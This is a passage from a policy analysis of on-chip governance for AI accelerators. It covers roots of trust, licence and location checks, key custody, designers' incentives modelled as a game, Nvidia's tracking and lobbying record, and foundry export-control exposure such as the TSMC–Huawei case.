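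The next step is to give each chip its own secret. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, describes the procedure for Caliptra, a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia develop together. Either the chip or a separate security machine produces a random 512-bit secret. Factory equipment writes the secret, in scrambled form, into fuses, which are tiny switches that nobody can reset. When the chip starts, it unscrambles the secret and derives a pair of keys from it. It keeps the private key and sends out the public key with a certificate request, and the designer signs the certificate.

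If a factory wrote the same secret into two chips, a verifier could not tell them apart. If someone kept a copy of a chip's secret, they could impersonate that chip later. The Caliptra specification warns designers about both risks but leaves factory security up to them. An open design therefore gives outsiders no assurance about how secrets are written into chips unless they can also inspect the factory.

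Petrie's main design avoids the problem only for the licence check, because his blocks store a public key and no secret that could be stolen. But the random number in a licence request doesn't identify the chip that produced it. A regulator that wanted to refuse licences for smuggled chips would also need each request to be signed with the chip's own key, so careful key insertion matters for licensing as well as for attestation and location checks.

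### From package to running server

The packager has nothing to add if the licence check is on the main processor, but if the design uses a separate security chip or an enclosure, the packager has to add that part and could leave it out. Petrie and colleagues therefore want a monitored supply chain for the flexHEG's enclosures and guarantee processors.

A modern AI server contains several roots of trust besides those in its AI chips. On the switch tray of its GB200 system, which links the processors in a rack, Nvidia lists separate ones for the management controller, a programmable chip, the main processor and the network switch. Each signs measurements of its own firmware, and the management controller collects most of them for a remote verifier. A server maker would have to let licence requests and answers pass through these components. The path doesn't need to be secure, because the security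 blocks check every licence themselves. If the server maker does the job badly, the chips stop working and the customer complains. With a location check, by contrast, a chip that never answers keeps working unless some rule penalises the failure to answer.

The designer then signs the firmware. "Secure boot" lets a chip load only firmware with the designer's valid signature, and "rollback protection" makes it reject versions numbered below a minimum stored in its protected memory. In Petrie's design, the firmware only carries messages to and from the blocks. If the firmware performed the licence check instead, one badly written update could disable the check on every chip that installed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence name a minimum firmware version, so that an operator who skips updates eventually gets no valid licence. An operator with a three-month licence could still delay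 an update for up to three months.

The online service has to run for as long as the chip is in use. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what its attestation service reports, including whether a certificate has expired, whether Nvidia has revoked it, and whether the reference data for the firmware is valid. Customers with isolated machines can run the check locally, at the risk of using out-of-date revocation data. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring tool uses the same kind of evidence. A licensing service needs to be more reliable, because an outage longer than the licence period would stop lawful customers' chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup.

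### Who holds which key

A signature from a chip proves something only if the verifier knows that the key belongs to a real chip. The verifier can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed with one key, about who owns another. Nvidia uses four levels for the same switch tray. A root authority certifies an authority for this type of key, which Nvidia keeps at its headquarters. That authority certifies a separate authority for each manufacturing facility, and the facility's authority certifies the key in each device. For the H100, Nvidia issues a certificate for the public key that matches the private one in the chip's fuses.

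The device key shows which chip is answering, but not what firmware it is running. Caliptra adds that by deriving fresh secrets every time the chip starts:

S₁ = mix(S₀, fingerprint of the start-up firmware, security mode)

S₂ = mix(S₁, fingerprint of the main firmware)

S₀ comes from the secret in the fuses, and "mix" is a function that nobody can run backwards. Each secret produces a pair of keys, and the key from one stage signs the certificate for the next. Altered firmware has a different fingerprint, so it produces a different key and its certificate records the change. A chip left in an open debugging mode is also detectable. The verifier checks a signature made with the last key, then follows the certificates up to the designer's root.

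A thief who steals one device key can impersonate one chip. For example, the thief could make a smuggled chip appear to be at its approved address by answering location checks from there. The damage stays small unless someone copies keys in bulk at the factory.

Someone who controls a certificate authority's key can vouch for devices that do not exist or that lack the governance feature. With Nvidia's arrangement, a dishonest facility could do this only under its own name. Nvidia could then revoke the facility's certificate, but the legitimate devices that the facility had certified would no longer be trusted either. Misuse of the root key would undermine trust in the devices certified by every facility.

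The firmware-signing key is an even greater danger if the governance feature is in firmware. Every chip of that type would accept firmware signed with the key, including a version that omits the licence check. The designer holds the key and could sign such a version, as could a thief who stole it or a government with power over the designer. Caliptra also requires a signature from the chip's owner, so the owner can reject an update but cannot install firmware that the designer has not signed. This protects owners from the designer, but it also lets them refuse an update that a regulator wants.

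The licence-signing key never enters the chip. According to *Resourced Authority*, whoever holds it is in effect the governing authority, regardless of the law. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and a legitimate holder could stop a customer's machines by refusing to sign. If every copy were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign together, an arrangement that rival states might also use.

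The designer's control over certificates varies even within one company's products. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the ConnectX-8, a network card that lets customers add their own certificates. The board-level roots of trust on the switch tray accept only certificates that lead back to Nvidia. An outside regulator could build its own chain of trust on the network card, but would need Nvidia's help to do the same on the board.

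### What existing chips already have

Nvidia built up these protections over several generations. It added authentication of the GPU's firmware with the Volta chips, encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions with Turing and Ampere, and an on-chip root of trust with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Confidential computing grew out of a protected area of memory that Nvidia's GPUs already used to stop users from copying films. Engineers tried to reuse the idea to protect customers' data, but Ampere could support only part of it. The engineers asked for the missing circuits late in the H100's development, and Nvidia still included them.

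A location check can therefore be added quickly, since it needs a device key, a signature and some servers, and the H100 already has the first two. A basic licence check would take a moderate-sized firmware project, because secure boot and rollback protection already exist to keep the check in place. A reliable meter for arithmetic, or a way to determine what a training run did, would take longer because the existing circuits were not built for either purpose.

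Confidential computing has expanded since the H100, and Nvidia says its third generation covers a whole Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) lists 11 cloud providers adopting it, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. But a training run on 100,000 GPUs would need nearly 1,400 of these racks, and a verifier would have to combine the evidence from all of them.

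Confidential mode can also obstruct governance. On the H100, it turns off the performance counters because an attacker could use them to learn about a customer's work, but Petrie and Aarne list the same counters as a possible source for a usage meter. It also blocks other firms' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which an add-on governance module might need to do. Only Nvidia could open a protected channel for either purpose. The machine's operator can switch the mode on or off, so a regulator that relied on it would need a rule requiring its use.

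### Routes into the hardware

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to modify a chip: software, firmware, retrofitted parts and integrated hardware. The table lists the enclosure separately because an operator could combine it with any of the four.

| Route | Lead time | Main cost | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processor | Shortest, since companies are already building it | Time of developers and auditors | Can verify work, but the owner can run other software |
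| Firmware on existing chips | 2–4 years for a full flexHEG project if integration is easy, less for a basic licence check | The designer's engineers | Can block use, but has limited resistance to physical attack |
| Add-on module | 2–4 years if integration is easy | An extra or replacement part in each server | Can block use, if the owner cannot detach it |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | Cooling and repairs | Reveals tampering after the fact |
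| New silicon | 1–4 years to add, and 3.7–7.9 years in all to displace older chips | Redesign of every leading chip | Strongest |

The paper estimates that a third-party research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, but gives no separate figure for each route. Its staffing estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work before integration. Even $100 million is only about 0.1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026. Data centres would bear the larger cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of roughly 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the purpose.

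Software uses the security features of the server's processor and GPU to sign a record of the program and data in a training run. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing such tools in 2025. An auditor can check the record, but the owner can decline to produce one, as with any attestation. Petrie and Aarne think this approach might be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to cheat would be hard to hide.

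Firmware can do more because it runs on the chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for internal tasks, and one of them has access to everything in the GPU. These processors could run a licence check without new circuits. The chip accepts only signed firmware, so no outsider could add the check alone. But other companies make some parts of the server, and they could update the firmware on those parts without Nvidia.

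For an add-on module, Petrie and Aarne prefer the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Traffic between servers passes through it, and other firms, including Amazon, already make versions for Nvidia's systems. By encrypting this traffic, the card could control which machines work together. They estimate that encrypting an H100's ordinary connection to its server and network would take computing effort equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the much faster links between neighbouring GPUs would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to memory about 11%. However, large cloud companies have their own network hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

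An add-on module needs an enclosure because an owner might try to separate it from the chip it monitors. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show an inspector that someone opened it, and designers could adapt the seals and cameras used for nuclear materials. An enclosure that disables the chip in response to tampering, as in the flexHEG, has to react immediately, even when the power is off. Both kinds have to let out the chip's heat, which reaches 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. A box around a whole rack is easier to build than one around each chip, but technicians need to open it more often, and one successful break-in exposes every chip inside.

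Building the feature into new silicon avoids most of these compromises but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the feature to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until the older chips no longer matter for the most advanced AI. The second range depends on rapid growth in computing power and would be longer if growth slowed. Epoch AI found that the stock of Nvidia computing power was doubling every ten months. At that rate, if all new chips had the feature, the older ones would make up about 11% of the stock after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If a designer started in January 2027, the older chips would stop mattering for the most advanced AI between late 2030 and late 2034. O'Gara and colleagues conclude from such lead times that research cannot wait until a government decides it needs the feature.

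### Caliptra, a root of trust that rivals share

Petrie and Aarne's four-year figure covers changing every leading chip design, and a shared component could shorten the work. Caliptra is the most developed attempt at one. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022, and the design is free for anyone to use. The complete version has 1.64 million logic gates, according to Microsoft's post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01% of the transistors in an H100. Outside firms test each release with mathematical methods, and the project publishes the results.

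Caliptra 1.0, from 2024, gave a chip an identity and measured its firmware. Version 2.0 added secure boot, updates and recovery in 2025. Caliptra contains no location check, licence check or usage meter, but a designer could build any of them on top of it. The four founders control its direction. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that their committee decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Any two founders could therefore keep a governance feature out of the common design, although a single company could still add it to its own chips.

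Companies' adoption of Caliptra is harder to establish than their participation in the project. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* expected Microsoft and Google to require the design in all processors, network chips and storage controllers that suppliers sold to their data centres. By July 2025, the specification described Caliptra as "committed" for those two companies' own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" that October. None of these sources names an AI accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra, and a commitment to a future product is weaker evidence of adoption than a shipped chip. Nvidia helps to run the project, but its own certificate authority issues the certificates for the products described above.

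Work on the design was still active in late 2026. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October conference included version 2.2 and speakers from Intel and Marvell as well as the founders. Google and AMD engineers were to present a standard way for data-centre operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates on a device. Caliptra's developers expect to adopt it. A regulator could use the same method to enrol chips under its own authority, and would then have to trust the designer's certificate only once, at enrolment.

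### How much security the hardware can offer

The product documents support CNAS's warning about owners with physical access to the chip. Caliptra's specification covers attackers who hold the device, but excludes those who open the chip's package. Nvidia leaves the H100's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted because it considers the memory safe from "everyday physical attack tools". Both choices are reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but much less reassuring if the suspect is the data centre's owner.

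Stronger enclosures exist for other equipment. In April 2025, four devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but they are security processors, and makers would have to adapt the protection to AI accelerators, which run much hotter. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

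The cost of a break matters more than whether one is possible at all. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking at least 10,000 chips. That allows up to $100,000 per chip, more than the price of a new H100. But much of the money would go toward finding a method, and if that method worked on every chip, unlocking the next 10,000 would be cheap. Thousands of separate blocks are meant to prevent this by making the attacker repeat delicate work on each chip. This is plausible, but the circuit is still a proposal, and only tests on manufactured chips could show how much the repeated work would cost.

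Secrecy makes the existing protections harder to judge. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes a proprietary, very complex system that researchers struggle to inspect. Nvidia's customers may accept the company's assurances because they already trust it with their work. A government that relied on the same system to enforce a rule would need its own evidence that it works, and a foreign government would also want evidence that it contains no hidden controls.

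## What chip designers gain and lose

For a designer that sells chips, engineering is usually the smallest part of the cost of a governance feature. How customers and rivals respond matters far more.

### What a feature costs

A location check that runs in software or firmware is the cheapest option. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a lower estimate and urges designers to start experimenting on their own initiative. Nvidia could easily afford even the higher estimate, since it took in $12.5 million about every 14 minutes in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

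New circuits are more expensive. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI GPU costs over $500 million at the 5-nanometre generation and could cost over $700 million at 3 nanometres. A governance circuit would add only a little to that cost, but designers would have to finish it on the whole chip's schedule, and major changes typically take two to three years from concept to validation. If the circuit needed an extra month of testing, the chip would be a month late. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about $8.3 billion a week. Nvidia would still sell its older chips during the delay, but its customers would have another month to consider a rival's new ones.

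More precise location checks also tend to need more power or money, or to slow the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which machines regularly check that their neighbours are still nearby. The method does not reveal where the group is, but an owner could not move one machine unnoticed without moving all of them.

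A governance feature also exposes the designer to legal claims. If a licensing service failed and stopped a customer's data centre, the customer would probably want compensation from the designer. Location data creates a less obvious risk, because US export rules forbid a company to sell or service goods when it knows that someone has exported them illegally. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, told the Senate he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). A designer that received daily reports of silent or relocated chips would find it harder to say that, so tracking makes careless designers easier to prosecute, although it makes careful ones safer.

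Chip designers may lose the most from buyers' distrust. A foreign customer may suspect that a channel for reporting a chip's location could also carry its data, or that a later update could switch the chip off. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that location checks would create two new targets for attackers. One is the protected area of the chip, which would need an outside connection to respond to the checks. The other is the network of servers that measures the delay in the chip's response, which attackers could flood with traffic or mislead by slowing signals.

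For a simple location check, the danger to the chip seems overstated. The H100 already produces signed attestations for remote verifiers, and its protected area can pass a signed reply to the server's main processor without needing a network connection of its own. The servers do face a real danger, because a regulator would lose track of the chips if attackers took the network down.

Even slight distrust would cost Nvidia more than the engineering. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter, so each dollar of lost sales costs it about 75 cents of gross profit. Losing $17 million of sales a year, less than 0.004% of Nvidia's revenue at its current annual rate, would therefore cost it as much as the largest server network in CSIS's estimate. This supports CSIS's view that chipmakers worry mainly about looking like instruments of US regulation, and much less about the technical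 cost. Nvidia also depends on a few large buyers. One direct customer supplied 22% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 and another supplied 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

### What a feature earns

The largest potential gain for chip designers is permission to export more widely. With a working location check, officials could approve a large sale to a country they now restrict, and refuse the next order if the chips did not stay there.

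Tracking could also protect a designer from penalties. A US company pleaded guilty and paid $140 million after the Chinese military used its chip software to simulate hypersonic missiles, according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into whether anyone unlawfully rerouted Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. A designer with location data could stop supplying a suspicious buyer sooner and show investigators that it had tried to comply.

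Stopping smuggling would cost the designer some revenue, since it earns money from the first sale of chips that are later smuggled. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. If Nvidia had made them all and received their full value, they would have accounted for about 4% to 5% of its $130.5 billion revenue over almost the same period. Nvidia could sell those chips to other buyers while chips are scarce, but it would lose the sales in a glut.

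Other gains do not depend on a regulator. A stolen chip is worth less to a thief if it reports its location or stops working when its licence runs out. The software that checks location can also warn data centre operators about faults or missing machines, which is how Nvidia presented its tracking tool, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. But customers who buy such a service for their own benefit can usually stop using it, and smugglers would not install it.

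### Firms that sell chips and firms that keep them

Google can get many of these gains without worrying about buyers, because it keeps most of its TPUs. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security. Google did not comment. Google's cloud customers rent computing power and already trust it with their data, so a location check on the machines gives them little extra reason to leave.

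However, Google benefits from knowing where its chips are even if it doesn't tell a government. A licence that an outside authority could refuse to renew would be as unwelcome to Google as to any other operator. Google's position also becomes more like Nvidia's as it sells more TPUs to other companies. A Senate bill to halt export licences for advanced chips to China and other adversaries for at least 30 months covered Google's chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025).

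AMD depends on selling chips, as Nvidia does, but has a much smaller share of the market. If only Nvidia added an unpopular feature, AMD could gain many customers relative to its size. If only AMD added one, it could lose much of its business, while the extra orders would barely increase Nvidia's sales. Both companies have a reason to wait for the other to go first, but AMD's is stronger.

### A game with two designers

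A simple game shows how two chip designers can both leave out a feature that would benefit them if they both adopted it. The payoffs are invented, and the designers are equal in size. If neither includes the feature, both score 0. If only one includes it, that designer pays for the feature and loses wary customers, so it scores −3 while its rival scores +2. If both include it, neither loses customers to the other and both benefit from wider export permission, so each scores +1.

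| | B omits | B includes |
|---|---|---|
| A omits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +2, B: −3 |
| A includes | A: −3, B: +2 | A: +1, B: +1 |

If B omits the feature, A scores 0 by omitting it and −3 by including it. If B includes the feature, A scores 2 by omitting it and 1 by including it. A scores higher by omitting it in both cases. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both omit the feature and score 0, although each would score 1 if both included it.

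Now suppose that a government charges a penalty p to any designer that omits the feature. A's two scores for omitting it fall to −p and 2 − p:

If B includes it, A should include it when 1 > 2 − p, which means p > 1

If B omits it, A should include it when −3 > −p, which means p > 3

A penalty below 1 raises money but doesn't change either designer's choice. If the penalty is between 1 and 3, each designer does best by copying the other, so either both include the feature or both omit it and pay. Both outcomes are stable, meaning that neither designer can gain by changing its choice alone. If the penalty is above 3, each designer does better by including the feature whatever its rival does, so both end up at +1 and neither pays the penalty.

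In the middle range, the result depends on what each designer expects of the other. If A believes that B will include the feature with probability q, A should include it when:

q > (3 − p) ÷ 2

With a penalty of 2, A will include the feature only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. With a penalty of 2.5, a chance of just over one in four is enough. A public commitment by a major designer could therefore influence other designers as much as a larger fine would. An extra reward for including the feature, such as faster export approval, would have the same effect as a penalty of equal size.

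Designers often have to choose before they know the penalty, because a new circuit takes years. In December 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Congress up to a 65% chance of passing at least a couple of its pending chip measures, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate may be optimistic, and it isn't about tracking alone. But if a designer gave a tracking law the same 65% chance and expected a penalty of 5, the expected penalty would be 3.25, and the designer would have reason to start work before the law passed.

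### A rival the penalty cannot reach

Suppose a penalty covers both domestic designers, so that they act alike, and a foreign designer then enters the market. The foreign designer pays no penalty, so omitting the feature is always its best choice, as in the original game, and the outcome in which everyone includes the feature is no longer stable. The domestic designers now get −3 for including it and −p for omitting it, where p is the penalty. If p is below 3, they omit the feature and pay the penalty.

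A penalty above 3 still leads domestic designers to add the feature, but they lose 3 while the foreign designer gains 2. Some customers then move to chips without the feature, the opposite of what the government wanted. To leave its own designers better off than before the rule, the government would have to add a reward worth more than 3.

These results assume that a rival can supply the customers who leave, which the shortage of late 2026 largely prevented. Suppose the shortage meant that a designer that included the feature alone lost only 1 and its rival gained nothing. A designer would still do better to omit the feature if its rival omitted it (0 against −1), but would do better to include it if its rival did (1 against 0). Both including it would then be a stable outcome without any penalty, and a penalty just above 1 for omitting it would make inclusion the better choice whatever a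 foreign rival did.

### Nvidia's record

Nvidia at first said it could not track its products after sale, a claim it had made publicly by May 2025, according to Reuters. Around the same time, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But Foster and independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking.

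Nvidia's security chief set out the company's position in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post rejects any hardware control that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent, likening it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Its main security argument is that hackers will eventually find any secret way into a chip, and that a flaw in the hardware is permanent. However, the post accepts optional software that the user controls. An offline licence would clearly break Nvidia's rule, but an optional location check would not.

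The tracking tool of December 2025 was consistent with this position, because customers could choose whether to install it. This roughly matches the game's prediction that a seller acting alone will avoid the version that would frighten buyers and offer one that costs it almost nothing. The Decoder reports that software experts told Reuters a location check need not weaken a chip's security, which is further evidence against R Street's fears about the chip itself.

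Nvidia and its trade association also lobbied against export bills, but much of that lobbying concerned sales to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that September to oppose the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. A year later, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to remove or soften China provisions in the annual defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel helped direct the association's campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China.

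In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to tracking itself. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls on-chip mechanisms "potentially infeasible" and warns that costly and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. Foster, by contrast, says Nvidia privately told him that tracking is feasible, but the company has not confirmed this. He did not ask Nvidia why it was not adopting such measures voluntarily, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

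Foster's account has some support in a statement that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributes to Nvidia, which calls software location checks "technically feasible to develop". The association could still be right that nobody has shown such checks to be reliable across millions of chips. But the act would also accept inspections or statements by the company, which need no new technology, so doubts about on-chip mechanisms are a weak argument against the whole bill. Trade associations have also asked for proof at global scale before any mandate, but the Action Fund objects that nobody can provide it without first deploying the technology.

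Nvidia went further in November 2026, when it was under heavy political pressure. Congress was investigating its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of diverting chips to China. On 17 November, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. On 30 November, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking tool and would appoint a chief compliance officer. The tool already covered over 100,000 GPUs, so Nvidia was collecting some of the large-scale evidence that the trade associations had asked for. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that three days later, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

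This sequence fits the prediction that a designer will do more when it expects a larger penalty, but it does not prove that the penalty was the reason. Nvidia may have wanted to prevent a stricter law, or it may have learned something new about Megaspeed. The new requirement also does not apply to the American hyperscalers, the customers with the most bargaining power.

If including a feature together were really worth +1, as the basic game assumes, Nvidia and AMD should want a strong penalty that applied to both, because it would leave both better off. Neither has asked for one. They may fear a foreign rival that the penalty would not cover, or expect Washington to demand tracking without allowing more exports in return. Huang acknowledged in his testimony that no company can stop smuggling alone, but he called for a partnership with government, which is much weaker than a rule for every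 designer.

### How much China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, shows how quickly China's share of its revenue fell. The figures cover direct customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from China | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
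| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Reuters reported Nvidia's revenue from China for the year to January 2025 as $17 billion, or 13% of the total, because Nvidia did not yet classify customers by headquarters. The headquarters-based figure is $8 billion higher, which suggests that Chinese companies bought many chips through operations elsewhere. Even the newer figures may miss Chinese buyers. Customers based in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion in the latest year, and Nvidia notes that the final user may be in a different country from the direct customer.

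By late 2026, Nvidia was growing quickly without counting on China. Its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 assumed no revenue from data-centre processors there, according to secwatch.observer's summary, and Nvidia had made the same assumption in August. If China again supplied 9% of revenue, it would add about $13 billion to such a quarter, which helps to explain the lobbying.

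However, a location check would do little to win it. When Washington refuses to let a Chinese company buy a chip, it is worried about how the company will use the chip, and confirming that the chip is in China does not address that worry. Tracking is more useful for sales to countries such as Malaysia, where the authorised buyer may be harmless but the chip may end up with someone else. Nvidia's accounts do not show how large those sales could become. Customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in only $4.3 billion in the latest year, but that figure excludes data centres that American companies build abroad.

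### Whether tracking would lose sales or permit more of them

CSIS argues that tracking could damage the American lead it is meant to protect. If buyers saw American chips as a way for Washington to watch them, foreign designers could present their own chips as neutral. CSIS thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit even with inferior products, and that buyers in Asia and the Middle East might turn to them. China could also use the rule to justify more investment in its own chips.

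CSIS supports this with two comparisons. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry about US control through its software. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which officials would hold spare keys. Foreign firms responded by advertising alternatives without government access, and American companies lost business.

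Both comparisons are imperfect. The F-35's buyers also worried about rising costs and wanted more independence, so it is hard to say how many would have objected to the software alone. A country that rejects the F-35 can buy another modern fighter, but no European or Israeli company is among the five designers that supply most of the world's AI computing power. The Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, while a location check reveals only roughly where a machine is. A remotely enforced licence is closer to the Clipper chip, because an outside authority would hold a power the owner could not remove.

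The Action Fund replies that American companies already lose sales under the present system. Without tracking, officials must either restrict exports broadly and drive buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. Tracking would let them approve more sales and concentrate on the suspicious ones. The Action Fund also doubts that China could make enough chips to replace American ones, and says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. That figure looks out of date, because Chinese designers already supply much of their home market.

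In the game, the disagreement is about how many sales a designer loses to distrust and how many it gains through extra export permission. Neither CSIS nor the Action Fund estimates either amount. While the shortage lasts, the losses from a simple location check are likely to be small. CSIS's argument will be stronger if factories and memory makers catch up with demand and a foreign designer offers a competitive chip.

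The argument is also stronger against features that can switch a chip off. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to prove it had one before it could connect. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to see even a harmless location check as a first step towards licensing. To reassure them, a designer would need to show that a later firmware update could not add a licence check, which is difficult when the designer holds the signing key.

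Although CSIS and the Action Fund reach different conclusions, both expect verification to permit more sales. CSIS objects to making the feature compulsory and proposes instead that buyers who volunteer for verification get easier access to American chips. But a designer has to pay for the feature and face its customers' doubts before it knows whether the government will approve more exports. The promise of more exports would be more credible if the government published in advance which countries tracked chips could be sold to and in what quantities.

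## What foundries, memory makers and toolmakers gain and lose

A designer that leaves out a governance feature still needs a foundry, a memory maker and a packager to produce its chips. These suppliers cannot easily add the feature themselves, because a licence check has to fit into the designer's circuits and firmware. A foundry that altered a customer's layout could ruin the chip. Suppliers can refuse the order, but they need a way to tell which chips lack the feature and a reason to give up the sale.

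### What a foundry can learn from a design file

The designer sends the foundry a file that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry can measure the chip's area and recognise large, regular structures such as blocks of memory. It also knows which manufacturing process it will use and how many wafers the customer wants. US export limits depend on how fast the chip will do AI arithmetic, which is much harder to work out from billions of shapes. A contract may even forbid the foundry to analyse confidential parts of the file, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office.

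The file for one die (a single piece of silicon) does not show what the customer will combine it with. The bureau estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the density that the process allows. Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre:

250 mm² × 100 million = 25 billion transistors in one die

2 × 25 billion = 50 billion transistors in a package with two dies

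The foundry sees an order for a mid-sized chip, but another company may later join two of these chips into a powerful one. The foundry also cannot tell from the layout who designed the chip, what firmware it will run or who will use it.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

US rules had kept Huawei from ordering advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. According to a Reuters account in TechSpot, Huawei gave a chip design to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which took it to TSMC. TSMC made nearly 3 million of the chips, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*.

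In autumn 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator with several dies in one package, and found that TSMC had made one of them. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, although Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China if they were made with 7-nanometre or finer processes and could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same blacklist as Huawei.

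In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it (The Japan Times, 2025). The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million. The department had taken no official action by then. It usually starts by sending a proposed charging letter, and the company has 30 days to respond, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

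No settlement with TSMC is publicly known. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called the American toolmaker's fine the second-highest the bureau had ever imposed. The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid a larger one, $300 million, in 2023, so TSMC could not have been fined more than $252 million by February 2026. The status of the investigation since then is unclear.

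The size of the fine affects how carefully a foundry checks its customers. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum for sending about $126 million of equipment to the Chinese foundry SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Seagate's fine was only 27% of the $1.1 billion of disk drives that it had shipped to Huawei. Suppose a foundry earns a gross profit of half the value V of a suspicious order, and expects a fine of f × V with probability q. If it cares only about the money, it accepts the order when:

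0.5 × V > q × f × V, which means q < 0.5 ÷ f

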